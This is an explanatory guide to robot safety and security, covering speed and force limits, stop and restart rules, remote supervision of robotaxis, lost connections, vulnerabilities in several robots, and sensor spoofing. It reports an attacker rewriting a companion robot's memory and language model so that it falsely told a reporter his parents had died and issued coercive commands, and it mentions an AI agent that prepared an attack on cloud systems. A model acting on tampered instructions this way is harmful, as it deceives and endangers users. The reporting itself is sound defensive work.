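Some speed limits are fixed. For industrial robot applications, IBF Solutions lists a mandatory reduced-speed function with a maximum of 250 mm/s. Other limits depend on how close people are. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of the distance formula that solves for the robot's highest safe speed. With the hospital robot's figures and no margins, the robot may approach a person at 1.0 m/s from 1.1 metres away and at about 0.4 m/s from half a metre, and it must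 have stopped by 16 centimetres.

A force limit allows the robot to touch someone, but not hard enough to injure them. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) explains that the rule limits the energy that passes into the body, and so also limits the robot's speed. The highest speed is F/√(μk), where F is the greatest permitted force, k is the stiffness of the body part, and μ is the product of the moving masses of the person and the robot divided by their sum. With a limit of 100 newtons, a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre, and masses of 40 kg for the person and 60 kg for the robot, μ is 24 kg and the top speed is about 0.13 m/s. At that speed, a heavy delivery robot would take more than a minute to cover ten metres, so keeping its distance from people is usually more practical.

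Area limits keep the robot out of certain places. If the planner only puts a high penalty on entering an isolation ward, the monitor can still keep the robot out. An area limit can also surround the robot and move with it. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes an outer warning field that slows the robot gradually and an inner protective field that stops it. The stop zone in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) grows as the arm speeds up and shrinks as it slows. This zone added 11% to production time compared with no safety interventions.

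How the monitor intervenes can make a much bigger difference to the work. Parma and colleagues compared three monitors on a robot arm, using the same recordings of people's movements. With the ordinary monitor, which can only slow the arm along its path, the arm completed 41 laps of the task in 15,000 simulated seconds. With a monitor that also let it swerve, the arm completed 994 laps but strayed far from its path. A third monitor limited the swerving, and reduced the average path error by 63% in simulation and by about half on the real arm. This matters on a ward because a robot that swerves to avoid one patient may hit another. But the recorded people couldn't react to the arm, so the tests don't show how people would behave around it.

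When no command satisfies all the limits, their third monitor brakes as hard as the arm allows. Many robots could work the same way, with a complex controller doing the normal work and a monitor switching to a simple, well-tested one before the robot breaks a limit. For the delivery robot, the simple controller might only brake in a straight line. The monitor has to switch while there is still room to stop, because a robot that needs 20 centimetres to stop will hit a bed 10 centimetres away.

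The simple controller can also cause accidents. Sun and colleagues gave the G1 a stopping routine that moves it into a standard upright pose regardless of its surroundings. In most of the unsafe stops, the robot's legs stayed still but its upper body hit something on the way to that pose. A designer should test the stopping movement everywhere the robot works, especially near shelves and beds.

Monitors built against accidents may not hold against an adversary, as Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Not an Accident*.

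### Who may stop the robot, and who may restart it

The delivery robot should have a stop button on its body that anyone can press, including a visitor with no login, because a person in danger could be killed if they can't stop it. Someone might also press the button without good reason and halt a delivery of blood samples, but this usually causes only a delay. Restarting the robot should require authorization.

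Ding and colleagues built a cell in which the robot stays still after any stop until an operator has cleared the cause and confirmed the restart at a control panel. The hospital could likewise let anybody press the stop button, but require a staff badge and a look around the robot before it moves again. Doosan's robot arms allow a looser restart procedure. After a protective stop, a user can restart the work by pushing the arm, if this function is on and the tool is inside a set zone. This is convenient for trained factory workers, but on a ward it could let any visitor restart the robot.

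A remote stop needs more protection, because one person could use it to halt every robot in the building, perhaps leaving some of them blocking fire doors. For example, a flaw in the Vision 60, a four-legged robot, exposed its emergency stop to outsiders. The operator should log in at the start of the shift, so that pressing "stop" takes effect without another check. In the hospital example, a two-second login at the moment of danger would add 5.2 metres to the required distance.

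According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 standard also sets out when local control takes priority over remote control. In the hospital, a remote operator should not be able to restart a robot that a nurse has just stopped by hand. The standard requires wireless handsets to be paired, to detect a lost signal and to identify the robot they control.

| Way to stop | Who can use it | Main weakness | What to add |
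|---|---|---|---|
| Button on the robot | Anyone within reach | Pranks, and the person must get close to a moving robot | Restart by staff only, and buttons on more than one side |
| Scanner | Anyone who steps in front | Blind spots, and people can block the robot on purpose | An alert to staff when the robot stays blocked |
| Spoken "stop" | Anyone the microphone picks up | Noise, or a fault in the speech software | A physical button that works without the microphone |
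| Remote stop | Staff who have logged in | Network delays and stolen logins | A stop on the robot that works without the network |

The open stop button must also trigger the right kind of stop. On the robot that lifts patients, pressing it should make the arms hold still, and only trained staff should be able to lower the patient or release the grip. If pranks become common, the hospital can fit a clear cover that sounds an alarm when someone lifts it. The cover would delay a person in danger by perhaps half a second, so the hospital should try it with frail patients before fitting it to every robot.

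## Plan for remote supervision, lost connections and human takeover

When a robot stops, someone has to get it moving again, and in many fleets that person works in another building. A remote operator may steer the robot, approve its next planned action, or wait for an alarm. These jobs place very different demands on the operator and the connection.

### Steering, approving and watching for alarms

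Steering is the most demanding form of remote supervision because the operator needs continuous video, can handle only one robot at a time, and acts on delayed images. In 2026 US Senator Edward J. Markey questioned seven companies that make self-driving vehicles. Tesla replied that its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, while nearly all the others said their staff only advise.

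Average one-way delays ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, though Tesla gave no figure. At Motional, information takes 300 milliseconds to reach the operator and 80 to get back. With those delays, a car at 10 mph would travel 1.7 metres between filming an obstacle and receiving the command to brake, plus 4.5 metres for each second the operator took to react. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. May Mobility's delay averaged 100 to 140 milliseconds but reached 500 in the worst case, so a buyer should ask for the worst delay as well as the average.

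Approving doesn't require as good a connection, because the robot can stand still while the person looks. Waymo's robotaxis mostly work this way. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the driving software sends a question to a remote agent and can use or reject the answer. Nobody watches the car continuously between questions. For a stationary car, a wrong answer matters much more than a quarter-second delay.

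In January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car hit nobody. Senator Markey's office asks whether a slow connection gave the agent outdated information. That seems unlikely, because the bus was stopped with its stop arms out, so a slightly old picture would have shown the same thing.

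All seven companies had assured the senator that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. This is hard to guarantee when the software asks for advice because it can't answer the question itself. On the ward, when an operator confirms that a doorway is clear, the robot should proceed with its plan but keep its scanner active, so that it still stops if a patient is standing there. The scanner can't check whether a ward is in isolation, so the hospital could require a second person to confirm that.

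An operator who only responds to alarms can cover the most robots, but each robot has to detect its own problems. The operator's attention drifts during long quiet periods, and when an alarm comes, the operator has to work out where the robot is and whether it is still moving. The person who receives the alarm may also be unable to act on it. At Waymo, only a specialist team in the US could move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

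### A takeover that came too late

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from two investigation reports. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. Its software mistook the crash for a side impact and began to pull over, a manoeuvre meant to make the car safer. The car moved off a twentieth of a second after stopping and dragged her about 6 metres. It stopped again 8.8 seconds after the impact because the software had detected a slipping wheel, and otherwise might have gone on for up to 30 metres.

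Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds, when it was already pulling over. One of them later described seeing the pedestrian on the bonnet and hearing the bumps, according to interview notes quoted in the investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with California's regulator. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. But the first video clips from the car did not show the dragging, and the remote staff described the crash as a "minor collision". Cruise took two hours to raise the crash to the most serious grade. A bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman found no indication that Cruise ever did.

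A quicker operator would probably have made little difference. By the five-second mark, the car had been dragging her for about three seconds, and the operator had less than four seconds left to understand the picture and stop the car. It would have helped more if the car had stayed still until a person had checked, as Koopman recommends. Koopman suggests the designers may have wanted to clear the road quickly because stranded Cruise cars had already drawn heavy criticism.

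When a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica, it stopped in its lane almost immediately. The NTSB reports that a remote agent called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. This case was much easier to handle because the child had got up and walked away.

After any contact with a person, the hospital robot should hold still until a staff member has looked around and under it. Staff also need a way to release the brakes by hand, in case a wheel is resting on somebody's foot.

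The five seconds in the Cruise case cover only the connection, but a takeover also requires the operator to understand the situation and act correctly. Markey's office notes that no research or federal standard has established how much delay makes remote advice dangerous. The companies also refused to disclose how often their agents intervene. A hospital should therefore time its own takeovers, from the alarm to the first correct action, without telling operators when the test will happen. Even if 30 tests in a row meet the time limit, as many as one takeover in ten could miss it.

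### One operator for a hundred robots

Suppose a hospital group runs 100 robots, and each needs two minutes of help every four hours. That makes 200 minutes of work in every 240, so the calls occupy 0.83 of an operator on average. One operator looks like enough, but calls bunch up even on an ordinary day. If they arrive at random and each takes exactly two minutes, the average wait is:

**Wait = u × s / (2 × (1 − u))**

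Here u is the share of time the operator is busy and s is the length of a call. The wait is about five minutes, more than twice the length of the call. A second operator would cut it to about 15 seconds.

The formula assumes that the robots get into trouble independently. If a faulty map update stops the whole fleet, all 100 robots request help at once. The last robot then waits 198 minutes with one operator and 98 minutes with two. The hospital would need 20 operators to help every robot within ten minutes.

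Waymo's remote agents could not keep up with its cars' requests on 20 December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask an agent to confirm that they may proceed. Waymo (2026) told the regulator that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They had no notable trouble at first, but at about 5 pm a backlog of requests began to build, and some cars stood at intersections waiting for answers. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 pm. Its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that day, not all because of dark signals, and over 96% of those stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

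Emergency dispatchers struggled to reach Waymo. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports 31 calls from dispatchers to the company's hotline, including one of 53 minutes spent mostly on hold. A stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Reports of trouble peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended rides, because refusing new passengers does not move cars that are already stuck. The hotline had also failed in June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting an effective response.

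In Fortune (2025), Koopman called the blackout an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. But the cars' dependence on confirmation was a design choice, and Waymo has since changed it by adding a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there request confirmation less often. This reduces the agents' workload but removes a human check, so it is an improvement only if the cars handle dark signals well on their own. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but not how many crossings an agent had confirmed.

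Waymo also added an alert for a sudden rise in such requests. That would have helped during the blackout, because each agent handled requests one at a time while the backlog grew across the fleet. If the wait passes two minutes, the hospital's fleet server could, as well as raising an alert, stop sending out deliveries and have the robots that can still move go to parking places.

### What the robot should do when the connection drops

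A robot that loses its connection can stop, continue its task, return to base, or wait for a set time and then act. Several companies told Markey's office that their vehicles typically pull off the road if they cannot reach an agent in time.

On 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, China, many of them in the middle of the road. Police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The news site iFeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) attributes the outage to a lost connection with the cloud, which made the cars stop where they were, as programmed. Baidu had not published the cause by September, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

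Some cars stalled on overpasses and elevated roads, where passengers were stuck for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). Police reported no injuries, though iFeng mentions several rear-end collisions. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that one passenger's screen showed that help would arrive in about five minutes, but nobody had come ten minutes later. That passenger reached an agent with the SOS button and left the car, but iFeng reports that the button and the back-seat phone did not get others effective help.

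If the cloud explanation is right, remote staff lost contact with the cars just when the passengers needed their help. A better rule would have let each car continue slowly on its own sensors to the next exit or lay-by. According to iFeng, a draft mandatory standard in China takes this approach and requires the car's own system to cope when communication or remote help fails. Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) reports that the authorities also suspended new robotaxi licences.

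In a hospital, the right response can change within a few metres:

| Where the connection drops | Stop at once | Continue the task | Return to base | Wait, then act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a lift | Puts the lift out of use | Works if the robot can get out at the next open floor | May need another lift ride, which the robot has to request over the network | Blocks the lift during the wait |
| In a corridor | Avoids a collision, but may block a bed | Reasonable for a few seconds, but nobody can redirect the robot | Causes a queue if the whole fleet does it | Works well if the robot waits against the wall |
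| In a fire door | Holds the door open and obstructs the way out | Clears the doorway | May take the robot back through the door | Keeps the door open during the wait |

The rule should therefore depend on the robot's location. The robot's map can mark lifts and fire doors as places where it must not stand. If the connection drops, the robot stays out of these places or, if it is already in one, leaves slowly by the nearest clear side and parks against a wall. In a corridor it might continue for ten seconds, in case it has only hit a Wi-Fi dead spot, and then pull over. After ten minutes it could go to a parking bay, provided that the route avoids lifts and fire doors. The hospital should adjust both times after trying them out.

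The scanner must still be able to stop the robot throughout, so a person standing in front of the robot could trap it in a fire door. Staff therefore need to be able to push it out by hand.

Parking bays can fill up too. More than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks on 4 July 2026 and blocked it for hours (KQED, 2026). The hospital should spread its bays across the building and assign each robot a backup bay.

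### Handovers, rehearsals and spare capacity

A robot standing in a corridor might be parked, waiting for an answer, or about to reverse under a remote driver's control. A nurse who thinks it is parked may crouch behind it to pick something up. The robot should display its mode on every side, in words as well as colours: "driving itself", "remote driver", "waiting for help" or "stopped, staff must restart". The operator's screen should show the same label and how old the picture is, because a frozen video of an empty corridor looks like a live one. The robot should display a message that help will arrive in five minutes only if somebody is on the way.

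Control should pass between the robot and the operator in explicit steps. The robot stops, the operator requests control, and the robot confirms the request and changes its display. The steering commands work only after that. To hand control back, the operator ends the session, and the planner checks the robot's position and route before the robot moves. If the connection fails during a session, the robot should follow the lost-connection rule for its location. It should not resume its old task, because the operator may have taken over to stop that task. A stop command should work at any time without these steps.

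Staff also need to practise. Cruise had a written plan for serious incidents, but an employee told investigators that colleagues abandoned it during the 2023 crash because it was "too manually intensive". SFMTA wants regulators to require companies to have emergency plans that match the size of their fleets and to test them with the city in tabletop exercises and, where requested, on the road. The hospital could switch off the robots' Wi-Fi on one floor on a quiet morning, with robots in a lift, a corridor and a doorway. It should then count how many end up standing where they must not, and time how long staff take to reach them. Someone should also ring the support line during the exercise.

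Few hospitals could keep 20 operators on standby, so reducing the number of robots that need immediate help is cheaper. If a fault stops all 100 robots but only eight are in lifts or doorways, two operators can clear those eight first, in eight minutes. The other 92 can wait against the wall, and porters can push any that are in the way. Waymo has adopted a kind of triage since the blackout, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA).

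Operators also need to see the whole traffic jam. Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis blocked others during the blackout, so operators might have to move particular cars first to clear the road. The fleet server could save more time by letting an operator answer a repeated question once for the whole fleet. But a mistake like the agent's in Austin would then affect every robot, so the operator should try the answer on one robot first.

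## Secure the robot's connections, software and sensors

Remote supervision is safe only if the robot ignores commands from everyone except its supervisors. Armed forces and security teams use the Vision 60, the four-legged robot with the exposed emergency stop. It obeyed anyone who had joined its internal Wi-Fi network. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), an advisory from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, traces this to the robot's controller app, which did not require a login. An outsider could watch through the robot's cameras, steer it and manage its sensors.

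### Missing logins and unprotected messages

The app had two more flaws. A modified copy of the app could join the operator's session without the operator noticing. An outsider on the local network could disconnect the operator and keep them from regaining control, so this security vulnerability also created a control vulnerability.

Nine months earlier, INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025) had described three other flaws in the same robot. The robot did not encrypt or authenticate its messages, so another computer could pose as the operator's tablet. The network sockets on its body accepted any device, and the app contained login details that gave full control of the robot. INCIBE reported no fix for either set of flaws, and in December 2026 Modern Robotics still knew of none for the newer set. INCIBE lists no attacks that used the flaws. Without a fix,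 an owner can do little except control who gets near the robot and its network.

The robot should require a login and authenticate every message. The sender uses a secret key to compute a short code from the message, and the robot checks the code before it acts. Someone who alters the message or writes a new one without the key can't produce the right code. Each message also needs a counter or a time stamp, because otherwise someone could record an order to drive forward and resend it later.

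Encryption does not secure a connection unless the app also checks that it has reached the right server. Parts of the phone app of the vacuum maker ECOVACS encrypted their connection but did not properly check the server's certificate, which proves whose server it is. According to GCVE's *CVE-2024-52329* (2025), an outsider could therefore read or change the traffic and obtain the tokens that keep a user logged in. Version 3.0.0 of the app does not have the flaw.

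Messages between the robot's programs need protection too. The Vision 60 runs on ROS 2, the current version of the Robot Operating System, with authentication off by default. ROS 2 has optional security features that give each program its own certificate and a signed list of the topics it may read or publish. If the hospital robot used them, an intruder's program could not publish laser readings that appear to come from the scanner.

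These features take time to set up, and a mistake in a list can cut off a topic that the robot needs. They also delay messages. The delay depends on the processor and the size of each message, so the maker should measure it on the finished robot with every camera running. In the earlier braking example, each extra millisecond adds 2.6 millimetres to the required distance. A 10-millisecond delay would therefore add 2.6 centimetres, a small distance in a hospital corridor.

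The same delay could topple a humanoid robot whose balance software has to react within 10 milliseconds. A designer can keep that software on a single computer, so that its messages never cross a network, or authenticate the messages without encrypting them. The time limit on this one part doesn't justify leaving the whole robot unprotected.

Authentication can't guarantee that a message arrives. Someone who jams the radio signal can still cut off the operator, and the robot then has to follow its lost-connection rule. Authentication also can't detect that a program with a valid key is faulty.

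### Keys that work on other people's robots

A login protects a robot only if the server also checks that the account is allowed to use that robot. In August 2026 the security researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed flaws in the G1 EDU, a version of Unitree's humanoid robot. The robot accepted initial set-up messages over Bluetooth without pairing. Later set-up messages required a secret key, but Unitree's cloud service would give a robot's key to anyone with a Unitree account, without checking that they owned the robot. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that an outsider could use these weaknesses and a programming error to take full control of the computer that moves the robot.

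Laflamme also warned that one hijacked G1 could infect the next one in range, though he tested this on only two robots in one room. IEEE RAS had reported on a flaw that exposed whole fleets of Unitree robots in September 2025, so this kind of danger was not new to their owners.

Unitree added the missing ownership check in July 2026, before Laflamme published. The check stops the cloud service from giving out more keys, but anyone who had already obtained a robot's key could still use it. An outsider on the same network could also exploit a second flaw, which did not depend on the cloud. According to Modern Robotics, Unitree released robot software version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September. It reportedly blocks the attack, though Laflamme has not tested it. An owner should install the update anyway and ask Unitree whether it has replaced the old keys.

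Shark robot vacuums had a similar problem with permissions. Each vacuum used a certificate to connect to its maker's cloud service, which ran on Amazon Web Services. A researcher known as tokay0 found that one vacuum's certificate could be used to send commands to others in the same Amazon region. *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that this exposed live camera feeds, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords. A security tester quoted in *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026) calls the flaw a "classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure". The service could verify that a genuine Shark vacuum was connecting, but did not properly limit what that vacuum could do.

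The researcher watched one region for 24 hours and counted 1,517,605 serial numbers. About 44% of those vacuums gave a reply linked to the command feature. These figures indicate how many vacuums an attacker might have been able to reach, but they don't count hijackings, because he tested only vacuums he had bought. SharkNinja, the maker, fixed the problem in its cloud service on 20 July 2026, so owners did not have to install anything. Vacuum Wars' *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026) found no public evidence of attacks on customers.

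Five months earlier, the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal had found much the same weakness while trying to steer his DJI Romo vacuum with a game controller. An AI coding assistant helped him work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers. The servers accepted the credentials for his own vacuum as proof that he owned nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, according to Fortune (2026). He could have watched live video, switched on microphones and drawn floor plans of strangers' homes. DJI had reportedly fixed the weakness by 23 February, according to Semafor's *Robot vacuum hack exposes live video from 7,000 customers* (2026).

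Each robot should have its own secret key, preferably stored in a chip that prevents the key from being copied. If 100 hospital robots share one key and a thief extracts it from a robot awaiting repair, the hospital has to replace the key in all 100. With separate keys, the hospital can cancel the stolen one and keep the other 99 robots working.

The Shark case shows why the keys also need narrow permissions, which engineers call least privilege. A delivery robot's key should only let it read its own tasks and report its own position. A nurse's account might send robots to permitted destinations but not steer them, and a repair engineer's access might expire at the end of the visit. The fleet server is harder to restrict because it must command every robot. The hospital can still prevent it from raising speed limits and can require two people to approve a change to the whole fleet, although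 a single person should always be able to stop the fleet.

A buyer can check the most important permission without knowing how to hack, by asking the maker to set up two robots under separate accounts. The maker then shows that the first account can't see, command or obtain a key for the second robot, and that the robots can't command each other. The Unitree, Shark and DJI systems would each have failed part of this demonstration.

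### When the maker's servers expose the whole fleet

Azdoufal later found a much worse exposure at Energize Lab, which makes a talking companion robot called Eiliko. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) describes an investigation by The Verge, which found that he could read 13 million conversations from what appeared to be every active Eiliko. The company's service had also built profiles of its users, including more than 31,000 children. A reporter bought an Eiliko and, during a ten-minute conversation, asked whether it shared what it heard. It replied, "Your secrets are safe with me," but Azdoufal had the full transcript within minutes.

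Azdoufal could also rewrite the robot's memory and change how its language model responded. After he did so, the reporter's Eiliko falsely said that the reporter's parents had died in a car accident. It still warned against getting into a stranger's car, so some safeguards still worked, but in a later test it gave sexually explicit, coercive commands. Azdoufal said an attacker could make similar changes to the entire fleet at once. Energize Lab would not answer questions about the exposed data, and owners should assume the problem remains until the company demonstrates a fix.

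An Eiliko is a toy and can do little damage by moving, but a hospital robot can do more. If its interpreter runs on the maker's server, someone who changes the interpreter could change what "take this to the laboratory" means for every robot. The speed and area limits should sit in each robot's motion monitor, where the server can't change them. The maker should also test each change to the interpreter on one robot before it reaches the others. Testing this way slows down improvements, and neither measure protects the recordings. The surest way to protect them is not to keep them, but then the maker can't use them to find faults or train its models.

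Sometimes the maker receives data that the owner never agreed to send. In *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) examined a Unitree G1 and found that it stayed connected to outside servers and sent them sound, images, and data about its surroundings and motors, without notifying the user or obtaining explicit consent. He works for Alias Robotics, which sells robot security, but he took the robot apart and recorded its network traffic, which is better evidence than the datasheet.

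Encryption wouldn't solve this problem, because it protects data only on the way to the maker, who can read it on arrival. Mayoral-Vilches also found that the G1 encrypted its configuration files in two layers but used fixed keys, so someone could decode the files without access to the running robot.

Before buying a robot, a hospital should let it work for a week on a test network and record every address it contacts. The maker should be able to explain each address, and the hospital can then block any that remain unexplained. Blocking may also disable remote repairs, so the hospital needs to repeat the test with a fault that the maker has to diagnose.

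### Separate networks, signed updates and secure start-up

A compromised robot can also be used to attack the systems around it. On the same G1, Mayoral-Vilches ran an AI agent that mapped Unitree's cloud systems and prepared an attack on them. An intruder who took over a hospital robot could use it to look for weaknesses in the patient records system. Keeping the robots on their own network protects both the robots and the hospital's other systems.

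Separating a robot from other networks also lowers the risk from a software flaw until the flaw is fixed. In May 2026 the robot-arm maker Universal Robots disclosed a flaw in PolyScope 5, the software that runs many of its arms. An optional network service did not properly filter its input, so anyone who could reach it could run commands on the arm's controller without logging in. The flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 on the CVSS 3.1 severity scale. Universal Robots' *CVE-2026-8153* (2026) recommends installing version 5.25.1, which fixes it. Owners who can't update at once should put the robot behind a firewall, away from business networks, and switch the service off if they don't use it. If they do use it, they should limit which computers can reach it. GCVE's *ICSA-26-134-17* (2026) records that CISA also advised owners to minimise network exposure.

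Nobody had reported an attack through this flaw when the company published its advice, and a factory firewall would normally block an attack from the internet. A hospital can't rely on a firewall, because its network may contain thousands of computers and devices, and an intruder might already have infected any of them. Its robots should be able to reach the fleet server, the update service and the lift controls, and no other computer should be able to start a connection to them.

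An intruder who gets past the other defenses should still be unable to change the safety limits. In 2017 IOActive remotely took over the software of a Universal Robots arm and disabled key safety features, according to Fortune (2017). These arms often work next to people with no cage between them. On the hospital robot, the small safety controller that handles the scanner and stop button should accept new settings only from someone standing at the robot with a physical key. Staff would then have to visit 100 robots to change one limit, but a speed limit near patients shouldn't change often.

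An update can undo all of these protections if the robot accepts it from the wrong source. Several ECOVACS vacuums and their base stations installed software without checking its integrity and relied on a secret key built into the product. CISA's *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station (Update A)* warns that an attacker could send them malicious updates. The advisory covers seven models and product series and lists the first software version without the flaws for each.

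With signed updates, the maker keeps a private key and uses it to compute a signature for each new version. The robot checks the signature with a matching public key. This key cannot create signatures, so an intruder who takes a vacuum apart and finds the key still cannot sign a forged update. If ECOVACS had used this method properly, a forged update would have failed the check.

Secure start-up extends the check to every time the robot switches on. A chip that nobody can rewrite checks the first program, that program checks the next, and so on until the robot is running. This would detect whether someone had replaced the robot's software through its service socket. The robot should restart for this check in its parking bay, not in a lift, because a robot that fails can safely stay in the bay until an engineer comes.

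Old software versions are also a risk because their signatures remain valid, so an intruder can reinstall one with a known flaw if the robot accepts any signed version. But if the robot rejects every older version, the hospital can't go back when an update makes the robot misjudge doorways. A reasonable compromise is to allow a return to the previous version unless the update fixed a serious security flaw.

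| Measure | What it costs | What it fails to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Separate key for each robot | A key-loading step in the factory, and a system for cancelling keys | A server that accepts any valid key for any robot |
| Least privilege | Regular upkeep, and deliveries that fail when someone forgets a permission | Misuse by a person who properly holds the permission |
| Authenticated, encrypted messages | Processing time, and work to renew certificates before they expire | Jamming, and false commands from a program with a valid key |
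| Separate network | Extra equipment, and rules for every lift, door and repair service | Bluetooth, open sockets on the robot, and attacks through the maker's permitted connection |
| Signed updates | Strict protection of the signing key, and testing before each release | A thief who has the signing key, or a genuine update with a flaw |
| Secure start-up | A suitable chip, and engineers to rescue robots that fail the check | Attacks on genuine software after it has started |

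A small hospital can't do most of this itself, because the robot's maker has to provide the keys, signatures and start-up checks. But it can put the robot on a separate network this month. For a robot already in service, doing that and updating to the latest software are usually the best first steps.

### How long the maker will keep fixing flaws

A new robot with no known flaws can still be a bad purchase if nobody will repair the flaws that researchers find later. Mayoral-Vilches reports that robot makers often leave known flaws unrepaired, for several years on average. Buyers should therefore judge how a maker handles reports of flaws as well as how it builds robots.

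The researcher who found the Shark flaw reported it on 1 March 2026, and SharkNinja acknowledged the report on 12 March. He says the company was still reviewing it in late April and promised in July to fix the flaw by the 10th. The company missed that date, he published his findings in the middle of the month, and the fix followed about a week later. The repair took 141 days in total, although it didn't require any vacuum to install new software. SharkNinja had already promised a fix, so publication may only have sped it up. Still, the company had promised in its own policy to give regular updates to people who report flaws, and the researcher says it questioned how serious this one was.

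Unitree did better with Laflamme, who praised its security team for responding quickly and received $6,700 in rewards. The person who found DJI's flaw received $30,000. Rewards cost a company much less than an attack on its whole fleet would, and they give researchers a reason to report flaws privately. But rewards don't make a company fix the flaws, and a small maker may receive more poor reports than its engineers can read.

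A hospital should ask the maker for a security contact, a time limit for acknowledging reported flaws, and another for repairing those that could injure someone. The contract should also state when security updates end. If a robot lasts ten years and the maker supports it for five, new flaws will go unrepaired for the last five. The hospital can plan to retire the robot early or keep it on a closed network, where it would lose remote help. Neither plan works well if the maker goes out of business and the robot can't run without its cloud service, so the buyer should see the robot complete a delivery with that service switched off.

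The maker's country is a poor substitute for these promises. US authorities have restricted foreign-made robot vacuums, but Consumer Reports quotes the objection that the process for granting exemptions includes "not one question about encryption, or authentication". The process also doesn't cover what happens to the data when an owner sells the robot. Vacuums from SharkNinja, which is based in Massachusetts, had much the same flaw as those from its Chinese competitor DJI. Location can matter for other reasons, such as which government can demand the data, but a buyer still has to examine the product.

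Owners also need to install the maker's fixes, even though updates take time the robots would otherwise spend on deliveries. The hospital could update two robots on a Monday, measure their stopping distances, and update the rest later in the week. If outsiders can already exploit a flaw, the hospital should first take the robots off the network and have porters carry samples by hand for a day.

### False readings from genuine sensors

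A robot's internal messages can all be authentic and still contain false information. If someone feeds a laser scanner false signals, the scanner can send the planner properly signed data that shows a blocked corridor as empty. Surve and colleagues locate this weakness at the point where a physical signal becomes digital data, before any key or certificate can protect it.

Satellite positioning is a good place to start because one simple test catches crude attempts to fake its signals. A receiver works out its position from the timing of radio signals from satellites. These are very weak when they reach the ground, so a stronger false signal can shift the result. The hospital robot might use satellite positioning when it crosses the car park to another building, though not indoors.

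Suppose the robot moves at no more than 1 metre per second, receives a position once a second, and allows 3 metres for ordinary error. A new position more than 4 metres from the last one is implausible, and the robot should stop trusting the receiver. This plausibility test compares a reading with what is physically possible. It requires very little computation, but an attacker can get around it by shifting the false position gradually. At 20 centimetres per second, no single step looks wrong, but after a minute the robot is 12 metres off course and perhaps in the path of an ambulance.

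Comparing the position with the distance the wheels have turned would detect this drift. If the wheels measure distance to within 2%, their error at full speed grows by 2 centimetres per second. The false position would exceed both allowances after about 17 seconds, when the robot would be about 3.3 metres off course, which is still too far beside a road. A drift slower than 2 centimetres per second would never trigger the alarm, so the robot also needs a fixed reference, such as a scan of the buildings that it can match to its map.

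Attackers can deceive laser scanners and cameras in subtler ways. A laser scanner measures how long its light takes to return. Surve and colleagues describe research that has progressed from simple interference to making a scanner register false depths almost at will. Printed patterns can make object-recognition software misidentify what is in a camera's image, and researchers have studied whether these patterns work outside the laboratory. Sound can disturb the gyroscopes that help a robot balance. A notice that the robot interprets as an instruction is a separate problem, because the camera has captured the notice correctly.

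Whether an attack creates a false obstacle or hides a real one matters more than the technique used. A false obstacle makes the hospital robot stop, which anyone could do by standing in front of it. Hiding a patient is much more dangerous because the robot could hit them. The robot should therefore move only when both the scanner and the camera show a clear path.

As in the earlier example of the scanner and the brake, the low odds that both sensors will fail by chance offer little protection against an adversary. Someone who can reliably deceive the scanner leaves the robot with only the camera. Steam or a glass door could also confuse both sensors at once, without any attack.

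Surve and colleagues list other defences that make sensors harder to deceive. A scanner can vary its light in an unpredictable pattern and ignore any light that doesn't match. The software can also check that scans are consistent over time, since a patient can't vanish from the middle of a corridor between two scans. They describe these countermeasures as robust but note that researchers usually test them against one type of attack at a time. An attacker who deceived the scanner and the camera together might defeat these defences.

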